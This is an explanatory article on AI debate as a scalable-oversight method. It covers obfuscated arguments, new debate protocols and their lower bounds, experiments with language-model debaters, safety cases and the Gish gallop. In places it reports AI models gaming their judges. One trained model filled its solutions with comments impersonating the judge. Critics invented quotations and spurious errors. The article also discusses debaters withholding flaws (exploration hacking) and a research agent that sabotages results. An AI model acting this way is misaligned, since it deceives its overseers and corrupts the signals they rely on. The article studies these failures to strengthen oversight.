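Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result would still be news to most people who worried about the problem. Or she might think that proving a small Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post.

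The mathematics supports Barnes on this point. Prover-estimator debate protects the judge from false claims, but it does so partly by giving little reward to honest arguments that are long and need every step. When asked for a claim without a stable argument, she named conjunctive arguments and proofs that need every step to be correct, because errors can build up in them. She was describing the 2025 definition, under which such arguments didn't qualify as stable. Under the 2026 definition they qualify with ρ equal to q, the number of subclaims in a split, but an honest Alice is then guaranteed only 1/q^(d+1) of the final stake. In ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who guesses finds a single flaw with probability 1/q^d, so the new protocol offers no improvement for these arguments.

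Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. The disagreement is mostly about how common such arguments are. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. For the ball on a string, for instance, the arguments from energy and from the direction of the pull are separate, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other.

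She thought counterexamples were easy to find, though they might be rare. One, from Christiano, is unsupervised translation, in which a system learns a language without seeing any translated sentences. It may translate a sentence correctly, but it has no short argument that would convince someone who doesn't speak the language that the translation is right.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X, and a judge who can't see it must decide whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof that the textbook didn't use, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau chose this task as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

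Stability alone is also not enough. Irving pointed out that algebraic methods can rewrite almost any problem so that a lot of redundant evidence supports each answer. But Alice could not tell whether most of that evidence was true, and the completeness guarantee requires her to know.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 preprint offered a general way to make arguments stable. If every question a person must judge has many independent pieces of evidence, Alice can replace each judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace this method to John von Neumann's work on correcting errors. A judge would still need a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and according to the preprint, asking people about each piece separately can't establish this.

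*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post, examines what happens when the evidence isn't independent. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and posted the argument because nobody who does had checked it. The author accepts that the theorem is correct under its assumptions. The basic calculation is easy to verify.

Suppose there are 101 pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 10²⁴ cases. If all the evidence instead comes from one source that fails 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds. A judge who checks single pieces will find a 10% error rate in both cases.

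Weaker correlations also matter. According to the post, if the pairwise correlation is 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and not trusting the majority if the estimate is too high, but notes that a patient liar could first build up a good record.

Some correlations are worse than a shared source that always fails completely. Suppose a random 51 of the 101 pieces fail together just under 20% of the time. Each piece is still wrong only 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often as with the shared source. The corrected definition of stability allows Bob to claim this kind of correlation, which gives a unanimous majority vote a ρ of about 2.

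The theorem that the post examines guaranteed a value of one half. The corrected definition rules out that value, so the theorem can't hold in that form for the 2026 protocol, and the new completeness proof assumes that Alice's splits are ρ-stable. But the post's concern still applies to anyone who builds an argument from a majority of the evidence. If the evidence shares a hidden flaw, the argument can be stable even though its conclusion is false, and an honest Alice who trusts the evidence will defend that conclusion.

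## Refusing fragile arguments: a simpler protocol and a limit on all such protocols

Prover-estimator debate discourages fragile arguments only by shrinking Alice's reward. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found the error in its first main theorem, later designed a protocol with Brown-Cohen that rejects such arguments outright. Li and colleagues published it in October 2026. In this protocol, Bob works out how easily a few wrong answers could overturn Alice's conclusion, rather than estimating how likely each subclaim is. He then either objects that her argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random.

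### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, a number of splits d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive a split may be. Alice answers the question. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers every one of them. Under the agreed rule, these answers must lead to the answer she gave for the claim, or she loses at once.
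2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using weights that come out of the same computation. Alice must now defend her answer to it.

After the last split, a person answers the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches, and loses if it doesn't.

The paper's running example is an AI system that has finished a social science research project. Suppose Alice defends the system's choice of statistical model, and under the agreed rule the choice stands if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

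Alice needs at least 50 good papers. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 papers she counted must be bad. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so his chance of picking a bad one is at least 17/66, slightly more than one in four. He ignores the other 33 because Alice has already conceded them.

His chance may be as low as 1 in 50 if Alice says that only 50 papers support the model, and 1 in 99 if she makes a conjunctive argument with 99 steps. The fractional block sensitivities are the inverses of these chances, 50 and 99.

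### The linear program behind Bob's choice

A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that the conclusion would reverse if Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims were wrong. In the example, any 17 or 18 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block.

The number ρ is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible under conditions that are themselves simple sums. Two different programs have the same solution:

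- Give every sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For each subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Make the total of all w(B) as large as possible.
- Give every subclaim i a weight t(i) of zero or more. In each sensitive block, the weights of the subclaims must add up to at least 1. Make the total of all t(i) as small as possible.

With 66 of 99 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 meets the condition on t(i), because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading w(B) evenly over all blocks of 17 of these papers gives the same total, because each block's weight counts toward 17 papers and each of the 66 papers can carry a weight of at most 1.

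A short argument shows that neither side can do better. Let S be the sum of w(B)t(i) over all pairs in which subclaim i belongs to block B. S is at least the total of w(B), because the t(i) in each block add up to at least 1. S is also at most the total of t(i), because the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. So the total of w(B) can never exceed the total of t(i), and if the two are equal, the first is as large as possible and the second as small as possible. The duality theorem for linear programs guarantees that these best totals are always equal.

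The w(B) describe how a dishonest Bob in prover-estimator debate would spread his doubts over a sound argument, and the t(i) describe where an honest Bob should look for a lie. This is why the older protocol's stability condition and the new protocol's sensitivity check allow exactly the same arguments.

Complexity theorists knew both programs long before anyone applied them to debate. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes them as a packing problem, fitting in as many blocks as possible, and a hitting problem, putting some weight in every block. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits Tal with introducing the fractional measures in 2013 and proving them equal. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that if the weights w(B) may only be 0 or 1, the result is plain block sensitivity, the largest number of blocks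 that don't overlap. Here it would be 3, because at most three such blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers.

Bob picks subclaim i with probability t(i) divided by the total of all the weights. In the example, this gives each of the 66 papers the same chance, but the weights can be very uneven. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires both that most of the 99 papers support the model and that the data set is authentic. A lie about the data set is enough by itself to overturn the conclusion, so that subclaim gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers keeps its weight of 1/17. The total is 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob picks the data set with probability 17/83, or about 20%, so he is as likely to catch Alice if she lies about the data set as he is to catch her if she lies about 17 papers. If he chose evenly among the 67 subclaims, he would have only a 1 in 67 chance of catching a lie about the data set.

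The agreed rule has to be simple enough for Bob to do this. An arbitrary rule for 99 subclaims can have up to 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, too many to list. For a majority vote, Bob can calculate the weights with one division, however many subclaims there are.

### Why a false claim gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split passes both checks. Some of her answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, because correct answers would have led to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

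When he does, Alice has to defend a false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies there. After d splits, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, she has either already lost by failing a check or is still defending a false answer. If she is still defending one, a person gives the right answer and she loses.

The table shows how ρᵈ grows when every claim in a debate of five splits rests on the same kind of argument.

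| Alice's argument | Wrong answers that would overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 17 | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 steps must be true | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

The full tree of subclaims has 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, leaves in all three cases. With the limit set at 4, a debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie. For the conjunctive argument, the protocol is no better than picking a leaf at random.

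The judge therefore learns very little from one debate and has to repeat it. An honest Alice never loses, provided that she can find a split within the limit for every claim and knows the answer to every subclaim, so the judge can reject her claim after a single loss. About 4,700 debates are enough to catch a liar with 99% probability. In each debate, Alice answers 5 × 99 = 495 subclaims and a person answers one question at the end. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer for the same question, but Alice and Bob would have to work out all 9.5 billion leaves.

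Rejecting a claim after one loss is risky if people make mistakes. The theorem assumes that human judgement gives every question a fixed, correct answer. If people answer wrongly 1% of the time at random, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates and a liar only about five more, so the judge could hardly tell them apart. Asking five people each final question and taking the majority answer would reduce the chance that an honest Alice loses even once to about 5%, but only if the five make their mistakes independently.

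### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, or even whether any is. Alice gains nothing by choosing subclaims that nobody can settle, because Bob's weights depend only on her answers and the agreed rule.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is dominant, so you don't need to guess what the others will bid. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, because the best move depends on the opponent's.

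In the new protocol, an honest Alice who meets the conditions wins every debate, whatever Bob does. Bob's strategy is also the same for every Alice, so developers don't have to retrain him whenever she changes, as they may have to in prover-estimator debate.

Following the rules is "dominant" for Bob only in a qualified sense, because if he happens to know which paper is bad, he does better in a single debate by picking it than by drawing at random. The theorem supports the conclusion that, over enough repetitions, a Bob who follows the rules will almost certainly beat any false claim.

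The guarantee also holds for each question separately, not only on average as in prover-estimator debate. The chance of at least 1/ρᵈ applies to every false claim, including one that Alice chose because it is unusually hard to refute. The number of debates needed is about the same, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues also estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal.

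An honest Alice who has only fragile arguments still loses, and sooner than before, at the first sensitivity check. The judge could accept more fragile arguments by raising the sensitivity limit, but with five splits, raising it from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of debates by 32.

### A limit on every protocol that only asks questions

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which here means that nobody can see how an answer comes about or deduce it from other answers. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes this assumption.

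The proof makes assumptions that favor the honest side. It merges an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree of subclaims at the start and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. The checker's only limit is that it can ask the oracle at most m questions.

A conjunctive argument with 99 steps shows how the proof works. Suppose people would approve every step, so Alice's claim is true, and the checker asks about 33 of them. However it chooses, there is some step that it asks about at most a third of the time. Now suppose people would reject only that step, and Alice behaves exactly as before. Her claim is now false, but at least two thirds of the time the checker gets the same answers and messages as when it was true. It must then reach the same verdict, so it can't be reliable in both cases.

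In general, the hidden change is a sensitive block of leaves, and the weights w(B) show that there is always one the checker is unlikely to touch. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the probability that the checker accepts differs between the two cases by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that gives the right verdict 99% of the time in both cases must therefore ask at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. The new protocol reaches that confidence with about 4.6 × ρᵈ, less than five times that minimum. The paper acknowledges that, for ordinary randomised proof-checking, the same bound already followed from a 2016 result by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan on how sensitivity multiplies when one function feeds into another.

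For a conjunctive argument, ρᵈ is the number of leaves. A checker must ask about 98% of them to be 99% reliable, so no way of organising the debate can save much work. The factoring argument needs both halves of every range and has a ρ of only 2, but after 1,024 rounds of splitting it has 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves.

The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, including his predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore need only a single human answer without contradicting the theorem, because Bob has worked out the other answers by prediction. The theorem limits how much total work an honest side can avoid, but a judge with very little time can still decide a long conjunctive argument if the debaters can write all of it out.

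The bound also applies only to a given way of splitting the claim. Alice may have another argument for the same conclusion that is far less sensitive. The proof also assumes that the leaves are all different questions, so it doesn't cover a case where 99 subclaims reduce to the same question and one answer settles them all.

The bound is strong because of the black-box assumption, which is probably too pessimistic for some subjects. In the proof, a leaf that nobody has asked about could have any answer. But in mathematics the answers to related questions constrain each other, and, as Barnes noted, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a lemma is right. The theorem doesn't rule out a protocol that uses such knowledge, but it shows that the protocol would have to use more than questions and answers.

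Li and colleagues suggest two possible ways around this limit. Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice to exploit her limited computing power, an approach attempted in the proposal to plant questions with hidden answers. Or a protocol might relax the black-box assumption, as Shamir's proof does for ordinary computations, though they find it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgement.

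Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that debaters write the parts of an argument that fail if any step is wrong, such as mathematical proofs, in Lean, so that a computer can check them. Debaters would keep debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Checking a proof takes as many steps as the proof has, but a computer can do billions of them.

### What extra assumptions buy

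The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues avoid these drawbacks by assuming more about the computation or the oracle. They need some such assumption because, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, no short argument can verify every computation that queries a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern. This holds even if the judge can question the prover and only has to be safe from provers limited to feasible computation.

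One of the two assumptions is ε-robustness, which means that the output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The simplest protocol for such computations has four steps:

1. Alice runs the whole computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the judge a short hash of the list, which commits her to it.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that a list with this hash leads to the output she claims.
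3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and rejects Alice's claim if any answer is wrong.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the judge has at most about a 14% chance of missing all of them. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. The protocol doesn't need Bob, but the cryptography protects the judge only from provers limited to feasible computation. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is safe against unlimited provers, but it requires more work from the judge.

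Robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. An ε-robust computation has a ρ of at most about 1/ε, but a low ρ doesn't imply robustness. The argument about the papers and the data set has a ρ of 4.9, yet one wrong answer in 100 can overturn it, so a judge who samples evenly would have to check nearly everything.

The two protocols differ more in the prover's work than in the number of questions people must answer. In the tree of five splits where 66 of 99 subclaims hold every time, at least 17⁵, or 1.4 million, of the 9.5 billion leaves must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which is about one in 6,700. For an 86% chance of catching a lie, people must then answer about 13,400 questions in the robust protocol. Li and colleagues' protocol needs about 2,000 debates for the same chance, with one question each. But in the robust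 protocol Alice must first answer all 9.5 billion leaves, while in 2,000 debates she would answer about a million subclaims.

In return, Chen and colleagues' protocol doesn't need an opponent who wants to win or can understand the argument. But it needs the whole computation to be fixed at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her tree as the debate goes on.

Their other assumption is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A single query is then enough, even when the output depends on every answer. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, so they differ almost everywhere. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point from a very large range, asks Alice for the value of both polynomials there, and queries the oracle to check that the second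 value is the correct answer to the first. If she has lied about even one answer, this check will almost certainly fail.

This escapes the lower bound because the proof depends on changing a few answers without changing the rest, which is impossible with a low-degree polynomial. But the judge's random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A computer can use a formula to extend a database to such points, and Chen and colleagues suggest applying the method to data sets such as the web, but we can't expect a person's answers to meaningless questions to fit a formula.

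Robustness is the remaining question for human judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people can make a task robust, but they haven't formalised the idea. They also leave open which realistic oversight tasks meet the condition and whether their protocols can run efficiently in practice.

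## Debates between language models: what the experiments have tested

The theorems show that an obfuscated argument can beat an honest debater of limited power, but they don't show how often AI systems would produce one. Language models have debated in many experiments since 2023. None of the experiments described below planted a flaw that both debaters knew existed but neither could find, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still listed whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted" among its open questions.

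Most of the experiments could not have shown the problem, because the honest debater had some other way to expose a lie.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early studies mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The debaters read the passage and argue for different answers. The judge sees only their arguments and the excerpts they quote. This gives the debaters an advantage over the judge, which stands in for the advantage a very capable AI system would have over a person.

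In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not help human judges answer these questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that longer debates did. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Debates between copies of GPT-4 had no such advantage over consultancy.

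A year later, better AI debaters did help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues report that weaker models judging the debates were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

We can learn little about obfuscated arguments from these results. Suppose Alice claims that a character in a story left town to find work, when in the story she left because she was ill. Bob searches a few thousand words, finds the sentence that gives the real reason and quotes it. Any lie about the story contradicts a text that Bob can read in full, but he cannot look up the factors of RSA-2048 anywhere.

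*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer on these tasks. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

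If obfuscation were an easy way to win, judges should get worse as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues found the opposite when they selected for persuasive arguments, as did *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), in which debate strategies evolved through tournaments. These results are mildly reassuring but indirect, and the 2025 paper describes its finding as relatively weak evidence about what happens under optimal play.

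### Code, logic and unfamiliar facts

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles with known answers.

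In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 when it heard a critic as well as the proposer. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked less itself when there was a critic. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct rulings without a critic and in 16–31% with one.

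The concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, because the critic can refute a faulty program without finding the fault, by naming an input that makes it return the wrong result. In the puzzles, the critic can point to an inconsistency in the proposed answer. Code would be a fair test of obfuscated arguments only if failures were as hard to find as the factors of a large number, as with a backdoor triggered by one secret input. Elasky and colleagues give a different reason, that the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal, with particular differences in computing power. This describes the problem poorly, since Barnes and Christiano encountered it in debates of many rounds between equally able people.

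The debates were also too short to test obfuscation, because an obfuscated argument needs many rounds of splitting before its flaw becomes hard to find. On the pairings where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with the verdicts of judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy didn't help them. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the subject, which made the task hard, but 57.6% is still not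 much better than guessing.

AI judges started much higher. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Here too, the honest debater usually had a fact to state, and a 600-word debate cannot fit an argument too long to check.

Questions of judgement leave more room for long arguments, but they are harder to score. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions to which neither the judge nor the debaters know a correct answer, so nobody can count how often a false argument wins these debates.

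### Training a critic

Debaters have a stronger incentive to win dishonestly if they are trained on the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model acting as judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

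The researchers then trained the same model to play both Alice, who writes the solution, and Bob, who criticises it, and the judge's rulings stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

Bob also used dishonest methods. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts, so the researchers imposed a 150-word limit. When they weakened the judge, he made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw critics win with spurious objections in a similar experiment on easier problems.

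A made-up quotation is not an obfuscated argument, because Alice can say exactly what is wrong with it. It fools the judge only if the judge is careless. The theorems exclude this failure by assuming that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

Another result may be closer to the original problem. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob alone, using the correct answers. He learned to tell accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or its feedback noisy. But Bob may also have been in the position of an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, knowing that some solutions were wrong without knowing where. He could solve the problem himself, get a different answer, and still not see which of Alice's steps had failed.

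The researchers can't tell these explanations apart because they checked only final answers. To tell them apart, they could ask Bob for the first wrong step and have a mathematician check it.

### Criticising the criticism

Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise the first model's criticisms. Li and colleagues call this setup debate-like.

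The first model lists the errors in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If its reward depended only on matching the scores of human experts, it could get the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model on experts' assessments of such criticisms to check whether the errors were real and justified the score, and included its verdict in the first model's reward. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

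A critic who can tell that a proof is wrong but can't say where might well give it the right score but invent the reason. The improvement suggests that on olympiad problems a trained critic can usually find the real flaw. The evidence is weaker because the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the critic may partly have learned to write what that model scores highly.

The researchers also trained a model to write proofs that the critic would accept. On the hardest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, obtained 64 criticisms of each, and stopped when one proof had passed all 64. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

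Obfuscated arguments exploit the rule of accepting a proof because nobody finds an error. The rule works if each reading has a fair chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 5% and the readings are independent, a flawed proof passes 64 readings about 4% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it passes 94% of the time.

Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the genuine errors in its own proof. However, there were only four such failures in the three competitions they used. The proofs were also short enough for a model to read whole, so they lacked the main advantage of an obfuscated argument in doubly-efficient debate, which is that it is too long to read whole.

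The last two rounds of training relied on automatic labels, with a proof labelled correct if no attempt at criticism found a genuine error. Quality checks found that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but proofs with a kind of flaw that the models always missed would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

### What a direct test would need

Guan and Hou, who tried and failed to train prover-estimator debaters, describe a suitable benchmark with deep trees of subclaims, planted flaws, and steps that take much more work to check than to write. They would build it only once debaters can learn the game. Training their largest model for 120 rounds took four days, even on much shallower trees.

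There seems to be no published test in which AI debaters try to hide a flaw in an argument about physics problems or research claims. Physics problems like those in the 2020 human debates would be an obvious choice for such a test, because the correct answers are known and people have already built false arguments about them. Research claims are closer to what developers want to use debate for, but it may take months to establish whether one is true.

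### What a safety case would rest on

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that debate would be the main focus of its research on overseeing highly capable systems. It listed obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems and described how to change debate to avoid them as an area of active research.

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer's safety case would have to show before the developer relied on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and could sabotage the research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and the developers reset the data centre after each batch of work.

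The argument has four main claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best play, the agent is rarely wrong when they play their best, the error rate stays low in use because debate training continues, and the few remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim that the agent is rarely wrong. Debate is supposed to reach the same result as an impossibly long process in which people judge every branch of an argument. That process would expose a hidden flaw, so a debate that misses the flaw reaches a different result. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that the chosen protocol reproduces the long process closely enough. They expected to use prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished.

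| What the case needs | What supports it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Lying doesn't pay on average, even with obfuscated arguments | The corrected 2026 proof for prover-estimator debate | Theorem |
| A good enough opponent of limited size exists | The same proof | Theorem |
| Small errors about subclaims rarely change the conclusion | Nothing yet; the sketch leaves this blank | Neither |
| Training finds debaters who play well | A theoretical result about simpler games, and one small experiment that failed | Neither |
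| Debaters don't hold back good moves during training | No known method | Neither |
| People judge the last small question without systematic errors | Trial debates that researchers still have to run | Experiment, not yet done |
| Mistakes stay rare in use and can't add up to serious harm | Continued training, analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Neither |

The theorem is a less secure foundation than it appears in the table, because the first proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published contained an error and Barnes doubts how much the result settles. If the condition in the third row often fails, the agent may still be safe, but it will answer few questions.

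The newer protocol that rejects fragile arguments would help with the fourth row, because Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. But it also needs insensitive arguments, so it doesn't fill the blank.

Buhl and colleagues also point out that a proof about obfuscation wouldn't stop Alice from defining a term differently in different subclaims, as the physics debater did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and they hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

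The fifth row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a winning strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. Bob might see a flaw and keep quiet because he doesn't want people to learn that kind of counterargument. This looks the same to a judge as an obfuscated argument, because Bob names no flaw in either case. A test with planted flaws would have to establish that he had really tried.

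Kenton and colleagues offer mild evidence on whether training overcomes this sort of reluctance. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and she went back to solving the problems. Bob, instructed to mislead a weakened judge, kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him.

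## The Gish gallop: more false claims than there is time to answer

A dishonest debater can also win with errors that are easy to find, if the opponent doesn't have time to correct them all. People call this tactic the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research. According to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994), he had debated evolution far more than 300 times by then.

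The name "Gish gallop" comes from Eugenie Scott, the founding executive director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which supports the teaching of evolution. In *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), Scott used it for a debate format in which the creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour while the scientist has to keep quiet. In a 2023 newspaper column quoted by NCSE, she described it as the tactic of producing so much information, accurate or not, that the opponent can't refute it in the time available.

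Scott gives an example of why refuting a claim takes longer than making it. A creationist can say in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, admitted that the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast species change and never doubted that they do. She may also have to explain that a claim isn't true just because a famous scientist made it.

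Even if she deals with several claims this well, the audience remembers the others. Scott calls this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Perhaps the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, people think, but why didn't the scientist say anything about polonium halos? (These are tiny discoloured rings in rock, which some creationists cite as evidence of a sudden creation.)

### How many claims go unanswered

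Suppose each side has 45 minutes. The creationist makes a false claim every 30 seconds, and the scientist needs two minutes to refute each one. He makes 90 claims, which would take her three hours to refute. She refutes 22 and leaves 68 unanswered.

If both sides get twice as much time, he makes 180 claims and she refutes 45, so three quarters still go unanswered. With equal time, the share she can answer is the time it takes to make a claim divided by the time it takes to refute one, which is 30/120 here. A longer debate helps her only if he runs out of claims or if she gets more of the extra time.

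In 2013, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini suggested a worse ratio. Brandolini's law holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. At ten to one, the scientist would answer only nine of the 90 claims. The law was a joke with a serious point, inspired partly by a political talk show, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio.

How much more work it takes to refute a false claim than to make one probably varies a great deal. In one script that psychologists wrote for an experiment on vaccine debates, the opponent of vaccination speaks for about 110 words and the reply takes about 170, a ratio of only about 1.5. The ratio leaves out the work of learning enough to write the reply. Correcting a false result in a published study can take far more work than correcting a remark in a debate.

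### Stalling with true statements

A debater can use up an opponent's time without saying anything false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is the value of some function f of these features. Both debaters know every feature's value and take turns revealing one at a time. After N turns each, the judge estimates f from the revealed values. Lying doesn't help, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it, so the debaters only choose which truths to reveal.

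Suppose the right answer is 1 and a dishonest Bob argues for 0. Kovařík and Carey multiply f by a stalling function S(x, y) of two more features. S is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and otherwise S is 1. So x = 1 creates a problem that y = 1 fixes, and the two are equally unlikely.

In this world x and y are both 1, so S is 1 and the right answer doesn't change. At first the judge ignores them because the problem, x, is so improbable. When Bob reveals that x is 1, the judge's estimate falls to 0, because the fix, y, is just as improbable. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal that y is 1. Similarly, in a debate about whether a used car is safe, Bob might truthfully say that the manufacturer recalled its brakes, and Alice would have to reply that a garage has already replaced them.

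Bob can do this with every problem the question contains. A single problem may also need a fix with several parts, and the estimate stays at 0 until Alice has revealed all of them. If each side has ten turns and Bob opens with a problem whose fix has 12 parts, Alice runs out of turns and the judge decides for Bob, who has said nothing false. One unanswered point outweighs everything else Alice has established, much as it does for Scott's audiences.

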